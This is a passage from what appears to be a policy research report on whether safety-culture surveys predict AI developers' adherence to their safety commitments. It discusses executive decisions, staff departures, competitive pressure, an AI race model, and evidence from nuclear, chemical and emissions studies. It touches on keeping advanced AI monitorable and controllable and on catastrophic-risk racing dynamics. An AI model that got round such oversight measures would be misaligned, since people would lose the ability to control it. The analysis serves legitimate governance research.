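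The prediction about timing is harder to test because leaders change often. OpenAI removed the first head of its Preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, in July 2024, and his successor had left the role by April 2025. That same month, the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card and stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models. The timing could be a coincidence. If a company has three evenly spaced senior changes a year and an assessor counts any lapse within 90 days after one, about 74% of lapses will be counted by chance. The assessor should therefore choose in advance which changes count, and include only those involving people with real control over the commitment.

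### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote to this work, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

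OpenAI had three years left to meet the pledge and had published no schedule, so a shortfall in the first year was not necessarily a lapse. If the pledge was to the team that OpenAI disbanded, it is best coded as "broken". If it was to the whole field of work, OpenAI could argue that other teams' research counts, but it would need to publish figures to support this.

The case fits the executive explanation well, because researchers wanted the computing power and leaders allocated it. The people who described the refusals may have had grievances, but other reports from the period also describe a conflict between safety staff and the rest of the company. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Mira Murati, then a senior executive, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. It also quoted Leike's complaint that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny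 products".

The timing is less clear. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive, and three board members focused on the safety of highly advanced AI lost their seats. The reported refusals could have resulted from that change. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture had begun earlier. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over which research on AI risks the company published. If he is right, part of the workforce was pushing against openness about risk.

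Many safety staff left OpenAI soon after its board changed. The Decoder, citing Vox, counted at least seven departures among staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI, amid a reported loss of trust in Altman. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. A later fall in adherence to safety commitments could therefore have come from new leadership, the loss of safety staff, or both.

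Executives' decisions can also change under the same leader. Altman led OpenAI both when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and when it paused work on Astra.

### What Anthropic's staff told outsiders

One critic of Anthropic wrote that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. He had asked about a different promise, not to advance the state of AI capabilities, which he thought Anthropic had broken. Many employees denied that the company had made any such promise and contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to.

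Holden Karnofsky gave a quite different account of the same period. When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent about the RSP in their conversations, so the disagreement was between people at Anthropic.

An Anthropic researcher who had publicly defended the policy read it more narrowly. The researcher had argued that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, but had not claimed that the text would never change. Some of the employees may have meant the same thing. The critic's account is one person's recollection of private conversations, so nobody else can check the employees' exact words.

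If his account is accurate, a survey asking Anthropic's staff whether the company would stand by its commitment to pause could have produced a high score shortly before the company withdrew that commitment. Employees can sincerely believe in a commitment without knowing what their leaders are considering. A good survey would ask staff how they know what they report and let them answer "don't know".

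The case still doesn't show commercial executives overruling safety staff. Karnofsky worked on the RSP full-time as an adviser to the officer responsible for it, and he argued that the change would reduce risk. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he wasn't an ordinary employee.

Karnofsky's account also contains some of the best evidence that a safety project ordered by an executive depends for its success on hundreds of smaller decisions by staff. Defending Anthropic's models against jailbreaks required teams with different managers and priorities to build filters into the company's products, keep their running costs low, handle complaints from customers whose requests the filters wrongly blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Anthropic also had to get partners that offered its models to apply the same protections. Karnofsky believes that without the RSP, some people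 would have given this work priority and others would not, leaving the defences weak.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

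The researchers gave their account in an open letter on 8 October. As Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, tell it, each of them acted within the company's norms at the time:

- Korbak followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. He has said that OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
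- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

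*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the break-in. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether it enforced its rules fairly or used them as a pretext.

If the researchers are right, executives punished people for safety work, and OpenAI's staff culture may be much better than its leadership. If OpenAI is right, the episode was about how three employees handled information and is weak evidence of the company's priorities. The researchers also claim that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. This could be true on either account, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure what is allowed.

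An earlier dismissal is similarly hard to interpret. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Several disputed dismissals at one company are a reason to investigate, but they don't show which side is right in any of them.

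In the October letter, the three researchers also said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to retreat from a public commitment. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The company denied abandoning this commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. So far, the company's leaders appear to be keeping the promise, whatever their reasons for the dismissals.

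### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

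In response, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

This is the clearest public evidence of a gap between staff and executives, but two dozen sources at two large companies are too few to show how common their view is. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026 signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. According to the October letter, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

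The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, so concern about the pace of AI extends beyond junior staff. But someone can want governments to make a slowdown possible and still oppose one by their own company, and the statement mentions the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. It therefore can't show whether executives and staff would make the same decision about a particular launch.

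The employees' fears are useful to researchers because they came before the companies made their decisions. If executives are as careless as some sources believe, the companies can be expected to release these models before meeting their own safety requirements. Holding the models back until the safeguards are ready would count against this view, though outside pressure could also cause the delay.

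### Whether leadership is part of culture

One could object that it makes no sense to separate executives from culture. How much weight an organisation gives safety depends heavily on the people in charge. Zohar and Luria note that researchers usually identify managers' commitment to safety as the common factor behind safety-climate questionnaires. On this view, a lapse caused by executives is evidence of a poor safety culture rather than a confound.

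The objection is correct on the definition. But a survey that asks employees only about their own values and teams is still incomplete, because it omits the part of the culture that determines launch decisions. Leadership can also change much faster than habits. A new chief executive could reverse a company's priorities within a week, before most employees noticed.

Researchers could test how far the objection holds by asking staff to rate top management and checking whether the ratings predict later executive decisions. The factory study suggests they might, since workers' ratings of top managers tracked the hazards those managers controlled. But factory workers could see whether the company had fixed a dangerous machine, whereas most employees of an AI developer aren't present when executives discuss a launch. Anthropic's staff seem to have misjudged how firmly the company would hold to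 its policy.

### Measuring staff and executives separately

Researchers can follow Zohar and Luria by asking employees separate questions about top management and about their own manager. At an AI developer, they might ask whether executives give safety staff the authority they need, and whether the team's manager insists on careful testing when work is late. They should average the answers about executives across the company and the answers about managers within each team. In the factories Zohar and Luria studied, the two scores had a correlation of 0.41, so they shared only about 17% of their variation.

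Executives could also answer questions about themselves, but there are too few of them to stay anonymous, and they have reason to give flattering answers. Interviews with people who were present for past launch decisions would probably be more informative.

The small number of companies limits what these questions can show. Across the twelve developers with published frameworks, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so one as strong as the factories' 0.46 would not be significant. Teams are easier to study. A single developer with 40 comparable teams could reasonably test whether team culture predicts late tests, since a correlation of 0.38 would be significant there. Researchers may therefore confirm the workforce explanation first because they have more data on it.

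Anonymity matters even more after dismissals like those in October. Zohar and Luria's team collected the forms itself, promised confidentiality and kept managers from finding out who had taken part, and 88% of workers responded. But workers were reluctant to answer negatively worded questions, and the researchers left such questions out of the supervisor scale. Employees who fear for their jobs may similarly avoid criticising executives, which would make the leadership score too high where leadership was worst.

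### Departures and leaks

Departures can make a company's survey scores rise even when nothing has improved. Suppose ten members of a 20-person safety team rate top management at 2 out of 5 and the other ten rate it at 4, for an average of 3. If eight of the critics resign, the average rises to 3.7. Researchers can reduce this bias by following the same people over time and surveying them again when they leave.

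Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they aren't neutral witnesses. Some join competitors, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic, and some leave after a dispute. Others stay silent because they signed agreements not to criticise their former employer. Such agreements caused a controversy at OpenAI in 2024. An assessor should give more weight to former employees' specific claims that documents could confirm, such as a refused request for computing power, than to their general opinions of a company's culture.

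Leaks are also selective. Alarmed employees have more reason to call a reporter than satisfied ones, and reporters have more contacts at some companies than at others. The public knows a good deal about disagreements at OpenAI and Anthropic and much less about those at xAI or the Chinese developers, whose staff may be just as worried. Leaks can also lead a company to restrict information, as Anthropic did with its complete Risk Reports, partly because the reports were sensitive. Employees then know less about their executives' decisions, so their ratings of top management become less useful for predicting how the company will handle its next launch.

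## Competitive pressure as another explanation for lapses

An executive who overrules her safety staff may care about safety as much as they do. She may think that if her company waits, a rival will take its customers and investors, and the delay will achieve nothing. If every executive in the industry faces the same choice, any developer would lapse sooner or later, whatever its culture. Such pressure could also explain why outside testers often get only about a week with a new model.

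Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that the investors and computing providers who fund the largest training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that began with safety as its aim has to behave like the others to stay at the frontier. Gallagher quotes their prediction that frameworks like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

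### What the companies say about their rivals

Gallagher reports that when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without some input from regulators.

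Pressure can also affect a company's judgement before any commitment applies. Holden Karnofsky, who criticised Anthropic's old policy for discouraging it from declaring dangerous capabilities, didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a company did give in to that pressure, it would report no dangerous capability, so its commitment to add safeguards would never apply and its adherence record would show no lapse.

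Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote competition into their frameworks:

| Framework | What rivals have to do | How the company may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" develops AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while making the case to the US government for regulation |
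| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards after announcing it, but keep them stronger than the rival's and avoid meaningfully raising overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals adopt stronger safeguards, or fall clearly behind | Strengthen its own safeguards |

The rule in the last row reverses the earlier one. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But if every developer adopted such a rule and none had a clear lead, no developer would have to strengthen its safeguards first.

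These clauses affect what counts as a lapse. OpenAI would be following its framework if it relaxed its safeguards within the stated limits after announcing that a rival had released an unprotected model. Relaxing them without that announcement would break the framework, however strong the competition was.

Companies seem more willing to cite competition when they change a commitment than when they break one. In the disputed releases described earlier, OpenAI cited ambiguous wording, Google said its model was experimental, and xAI said its model was built for coding. Competition may still have influenced all three releases, but the companies didn't give it as their reason.

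### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

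Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) had reported the same idea from Jakub Pachocki a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful developers fall behind. It says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

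The proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Nobody can yet keep or break it, so it doesn't belong in an adherence record. In the same post, OpenAI praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so it evidently wants to limit only part of that competition.

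### The convenience of blaming rivals

A company that blames its rivals for a lapse admits no fault, and outsiders can't observe what it would have done without competition. Because the developers all compete with each other, they can all give this explanation at once.

One way to test whether competitive pressure explains lapses is to look at promises that would put a company at little disadvantage against its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Competition does not explain very well why the company didn't make such promises.

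Another check is whether the company supports rules that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which counts in its favour. Williams and Freund still think it does less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning calls for, though they acknowledge the difficult political climate. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

### Competition and rule-breaking in other markets

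Researchers have measured the effect of competition on rule-breaking in markets with far more companies. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests on cars in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Private businesses, mostly garages, petrol stations and car dealers, ran the tests at 11,423 sites. The state fixed the price, so garages could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and they took their repair work elsewhere too.

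The researchers counted the other test sites within 0.2 miles of each garage. Each additional site raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they adjusted for the car's age, model and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

The pattern suggests cheating. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other sites were nearby. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for older cars, but had almost no effect for cars from model year 2001 onwards, whose test was harder to manipulate. If AI developers behave similarly, competition will do the most damage to commitments that outsiders can't easily check, such as those about internal testing. Much of its effect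 would then not appear in the public adherence record.

New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. xAI fits this pattern, since it entered the market years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has some of the clearest lapses, but one company is very little evidence.

Competition still explained only a small part of the differences between garages. Of those with no rival nearby, 9.6% were among the most lenient tenth in the state, compared with 10.4% of those with one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that inspectors who change jobs conform to the pass rate of their new workplace. That suggests each garage had its own rules or habits, which competition influenced but did not eliminate.

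Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* similarly reports that, in a study of carmakers, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating on emissions.

*Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite across American industry as a whole. The study checked 64,173 yearly records from 8,427 listed companies between 2000 and 2018 for federal penalties. It measured competition by how closely changes in rivals' product descriptions matched a company's own products. The share of records with at least one violation was 17% in the third with the least competition and 7.4% in the third with the most.

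Companies with violations also tended to be larger, but the link remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability and industry. They also found that violations fell at affected American manufacturers after 36 large cuts in import tariffs exposed them to more foreign competition. They are cautious about claiming that competition was the cause, and their data cover only violations that the authorities caught and penalised.

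The proposed explanation is that misconduct hurts a company more when customers, employees and investors can easily go elsewhere. Sales growth was weaker at companies with violations, especially in competitive markets.

The two results are compatible if the effect of competition depends on what customers want. Car owners wanted to pass the test, so they rewarded cheating, while few customers want to buy from a company that defrauds them. AI developers probably face both kinds of pressure. Customers who want a new model quickly, or who dislike filters that block legitimate requests, give a developer reason to cut safeguards. A business that entrusts confidential data to the same developer gives it reason to improve security. The earlier model of adherence subtracts competitive pressure from the odds of keeping any commitment, but for some commitments it should probably be added.

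### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about rivals into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the care that team took.

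A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The other teams value that safe win at 1 minus their "enmity", which is how much they mind another team winning.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Enmity is 0.4, so each team values a rival's safe win at 0.6.

1. If the leader takes full care, the second team can overtake it by reducing its own care to just under 0.8. That gives it almost an 80% chance of a safe win, which it prefers to the 0.6 it would get from losing.
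2. The leader therefore has to take less care, and it stays ahead once its care is down to 0.5.
3. To win from there, the second team would have to reduce its care below 0.3. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it, while losing is worth 0.3, which is half of 0.6. It stops trying to overtake.

In this version of the model, the leader's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the lead to 0.1 raises that chance to 75%, while halving enmity to 0.2 instead reduces it to zero.

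According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger, and surprisingly, more information can too, because teams that know more about one another take more risks. If perplexity scores were published, every developer could see how close its rivals are, which could make the race more dangerous if no agreed limit followed.

The model only partly supports the claim that any company would lapse. Every team faces the same race, but how much it cuts back on safety depends on enmity, an attitude toward rival teams. In the model, a team that shares Anthropic's fear of falling behind less careful developers has high enmity and takes less care. A company could have that fear because it cares about safety, so sincere concern for safety may not always make it more cautious.

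The model also has one race and one winner, with no customers, regulators or reputations. AI developers release new systems every few months and can lose business over a visible failure, so they have reasons to be careful that the model leaves out.

### Rival releases and the timing of lapses

If competition causes lapses, one might expect a rival's release shortly before each one. Such coincidences are easy to find because releases are so frequent. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, an average of one every 7.8 days. If each company made a quarter of them, any one company's three rivals together released something every 10.4 days. If releases come at random, then:

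chance of at least one rival release = 1 − e^(−length of window ÷ average gap)

For a 14-day window, this gives 1 − e^(−14/10.4), or 74%, so about three lapses in four would follow a rival's release within two weeks even if competition had no effect. The true figure for recent lapses is probably higher, because developers now release models more often than they did in 2018 and the list leaves out xAI and the Chinese companies. Clustered releases would lower it somewhat.

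If an assessor finds twelve lapses, about nine of them would come shortly after a rival's release by chance alone. Even eleven out of twelve would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Counting only major releases makes the test more useful. If one rival release in five is a serious threat, the average gap is 52 days and the chance falls to 24%. Seven lapses out of twelve would then be striking, since chance would produce that many only about 1% of the time. As with changes of leadership, the assessor has to choose in advance which releases count.

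Release dates can also fail to reflect real competitive pressure. A company may rush because it expects a rival to launch next month, and if the rival then delays, the dates will not show why the company hurried.

### Better comparisons

It is more informative to compare the same company under high and low pressure. An assessor could call pressure high when a rival's model has recently overtaken the company's best model on an independent ranking, then check whether the company is less likely to publish its system cards on time at those times. The company's culture should change little over a few months, so a difference would suggest that pressure affects publication. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card late and Gemini 3 Pro's on time. If its rivals were equally close on both occasions, competition can't explain the difference.

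The opposite comparison is between different companies under the same pressure. The Seoul signatories, for example, shared a deadline for publishing a safety framework. IBM and Samsung were among those that still had none ten months later, although they are less involved in the race for the most capable model than OpenAI or Google. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the race causes most lapses. But publishing a document takes little effort, so whether a company met the deadline is weak evidence of how it would behave when keeping a promise would delay a launch.

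Delays in Europe are a better guide to what companies will give up. GovAI found that 11% of the releases in its data reached the EU later than the US or not at all. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and UK mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Developers can evidently hold back a leading product from a large market, since EU users waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus app while that model ranked as the most capable in the world.

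These delays also support the companies' argument that they can't slow down alone, because data protection law applies to their rivals as well. The delays differed between companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, but this may reflect its products more than its culture, since image, audio and video features faced more obstacles than text.

### Culture as resistance to pressure

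A good objection to treating competition as a confound at all is that competition causes many of the conflicts between safety and other aims that test a company's culture. A researcher who excuses every lapse that happened under pressure excludes the cases in which culture matters most.

The objection calls for an interaction, in which the effect of pressure depends on culture. Take two invented developers, Halden and Marrick, and score culture as 1 for Halden and 0 for Marrick. Pressure is 1 when a rival has just overtaken the company and 0 otherwise. Suppose that:

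log-odds of keeping a commitment = 2 − 3 × pressure + 2 × culture × pressure

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Halden | 88% | 73% |
| Marrick | 88% | 27% |

If a researcher removes the high-pressure cases, the companies look identical. If the researcher keeps those cases but assumes that pressure lowers every company's log-odds of keeping a commitment by the same amount, the estimate will be an average that overstates the difference between the companies in quiet periods and understates it when a rival is ahead.

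Research on ordinary companies gives the idea some support. In *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, an earlier CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their study, Chen and three co-authors report that competition and good internal governance act as substitutes in reducing misconduct. Competition reduced violations in their study rather than causing them, but its effect depended on how the company was run.

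The objection can become circular, though. If "good culture" just means resisting pressure, every lapse is proof of bad culture by definition. Researchers can avoid this only by measuring culture separately, before the pressure begins. They also need to account for each company's finances, because a company with large profits from other products can afford to wait longer than one that depends on its next funding round, even if their staff and executives have identical priorities.

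Hermle and Leicht's prediction is compatible with an interaction at first but implies that it will disappear. They expect investors to force careful and careless companies to behave alike as training becomes more expensive, which would close the gap between Halden and Marrick under pressure. The prediction is wrong if companies with better survey scores continue to keep more of their costly commitments while a rival is ahead.

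## Studies in other industries of whether culture measures predict compliance

AI developers are too few, and their records too short, to show whether companies that score better on safety culture surveys keep more of their promises. Researchers have much more data on factories, hospitals and nuclear plants, most of it about whether workers follow safety rules and how often they get hurt.

### Workers and safety rules

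*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 90 published studies. It separated compliance (safe behaviour the employer requires) from participation (voluntary behaviour, such as helping colleagues or reporting wrongdoing). It also separated one worker's view of the safety climate from the view a group shares. The table gives the average correlations, which the researchers adjusted upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

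| Whose view of the safety climate | Compliance | Participation | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| A group's | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.39 |

The group figure for compliance is imprecise because it comes from four studies of 250 groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.64). Climate seems to be more closely linked to voluntary behaviour than to compliance, as Clarke also found in a 2006 meta-analysis. Christian and colleagues suggest this is because workers have to follow mandatory rules whatever the climate. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that meeting legal duties is weaker evidence of a company's culture than keeping voluntary promises.

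The link with accidents is much stronger for groups than for individuals. One reason may be that individual workers are rarely injured, so their records mostly reflect luck, while a group's total is more informative.

These averages may be too high. Christian and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed articles, and researchers who find no link are less likely to get their results published. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time, so most can't show whether the climate or the behaviour came first.

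### When injuries change the climate

Survey answers collected after injuries may correlate with those injuries because of reverse causation, meaning that the injuries changed the workers' answers. For example, a worker who sees a colleague break an arm may decide that managers don't care about safety, even if the safety climate did nothing to cause the injury.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the climate survey from studies that counted them afterwards. For groups and organisations, safety climate had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries (ten studies) and −0.24 with later injuries (eleven studies). The researchers call the difference very small, and with so few studies it could easily be chance. Clarke's meta-analysis had found a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33, as quoted by Beus and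 colleagues) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but it mixed individuals with groups. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, argues that in chemical processing, too, safety climate should both predict incidents and reflect past ones.

In the same way, a survey of an AI developer's staff in December could match a lapse in June without having predicted anything.

Surveying staff first solves this problem, but Beus and colleagues found that surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period. The average period was about nine months. An AI developer's commitments fall due only a few times a year, so a researcher might need several years to collect enough outcomes and would have to repeat the survey during that time.

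How well a survey predicts injuries also depends on what it asks. Workers' ratings of management's commitment to safety were among the best predictors of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30 across ten studies. Ratings of safety procedures didn't predict fewer injuries, though only four small studies had tested them. This is another reason to ask an AI developer's staff how committed its executives are to safety.

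Many surveys also asked workers how dangerous their jobs were. Beus and colleagues found that such questions strengthened the apparent link between safety climate and past injuries, because dangerous jobs injure more people however careful the employer is. A survey that asked AI staff whether their company's models were dangerous would have the same fault, since the answers would depend on the technology as well as the culture.

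### Nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the closest parallel to a comparison of AI developers. In the summer of 2010, the researchers surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear power sites, 97% of those then operating. They asked 60 questions on matters such as whether safety took priority over production. They then averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with eleven records of performance that the regulator and an industry institute kept for 2010 and 2011.

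The table leaves out two of the eleven, which are subsets of the inspectors' findings. A negative figure means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. Correlations stronger than −0.25 are statistically significant.

| Outcome | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' findings that point to a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Human errors | −0.36 | −0.22 |
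| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Recurring weaknesses that the site has not dealt with | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Lost power production | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Morrow and colleagues' survey was about as closely related to the next year's problems as to those of the survey year. The eleven correlations average −0.26 for 2010, the year of the survey, and −0.27 for 2011, although Morrow and colleagues conclude that the links tended to be stronger in the survey year. Of the 22 correlations, 13 were significant, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

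The inspectors' findings are the outcome most like adherence, because inspectors cite plants for lapses that range from ignoring their own procedures to breaking regulations. Their correlation with the culture measure fell by half in 2011 and was no longer significant. With 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.05, so the data are consistent with no correlation or with one as strong as the year before.

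Even the 2010 figure may be too high. The count includes only findings that inspectors attributed to broader problems, such as poor work practices, and the regulator considers these problems related to safety culture. The survey and the inspectors may therefore have been partly measuring the same thing. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are more independent of the survey.

The 2011 correlations don't establish cause either, because sites with problems in 2010 may have continued to have them, and the researchers didn't adjust for this. An AI study could adjust for past lapses by checking whether survey scores predict a company's future lapses better than its past lapses do.

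Answers to one set of questions, about personal responsibility for safety, had little relation to most outcomes. Almost all staff agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. Employees of AI developers would probably also rate their own sense of responsibility highly, whatever their company did.

### Employee ratings and corporate misconduct

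Studies of corporate integrity are more relevant to whether executives will break a promise than studies of injuries and reactor shutdowns. Using surveys from more than 1,000 US firms, Guiso and colleagues found that performance was linked to the integrity employees perceived but not to the values companies advertised. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with increases of 0.09 standard deviations in profitability and 0.19 in Tobin's Q, a measure of how highly investors value a firm relative to its assets.

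These links are weak. The same study found that integrity ratings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at listed companies than at similar private ones. Ownership could therefore confound a comparison of AI developers, since Google and Meta are listed and some of their rivals are not.

*Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk* (Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch, 2017) studied rule-breaking directly. It combined more than 1.1 million employee ratings from the website Glassdoor into 14,282 yearly records of listed companies between 2008 and 2015. Companies whose staff gave lower ratings to "culture and values" were more likely to face class-action lawsuits from investors and enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for accounting fraud. They were also more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures.

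Their explanation is that managers who set unrealistic targets make employees unhappy and also tempt them to cheat. The link was stronger at companies with less independent boards, which suggests that culture matters more when other checks are weak. If that is also true of AI developers, a survey will predict adherence best at those whose executives face little oversight.

The timing offers some evidence against reverse causation. Ratings from the year of a fraud and the year before it predicted SEC enforcement, but ratings from the year after did not. Ji and colleagues still can't rule out that the fraud lowered the ratings, though they think it unlikely because so few employees take part in accounting fraud. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employees more likely to have inside information lowered their ratings during misconduct, and that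 these employees' ratings helped predict it.

That result weakens the claim that bad culture causes misconduct, but it makes employee ratings more useful as a warning. If engineers at an AI developer know that their company is skipping tests it promised to run, their survey answers could reveal the lapse before outsiders find it. The survey would then predict which lapses become public, even if it didn't measure their cause.

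### The chemical industry's code

Outsiders may learn less from a company's decision to join a voluntary code than from its employees' views. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt a code of environmental and safety practices. In its early years, the programme had no explicit sanctions for companies that ignored the code.

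King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

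The study didn't measure culture, so it can't show whether members with better cultures followed the code more closely. It does show that a researcher shouldn't treat signing a code as evidence of either good culture or good conduct. Like the early Responsible Care programme, the Seoul commitments have no penalties of their own, although AI developers promised to publish documents that outsiders can check.

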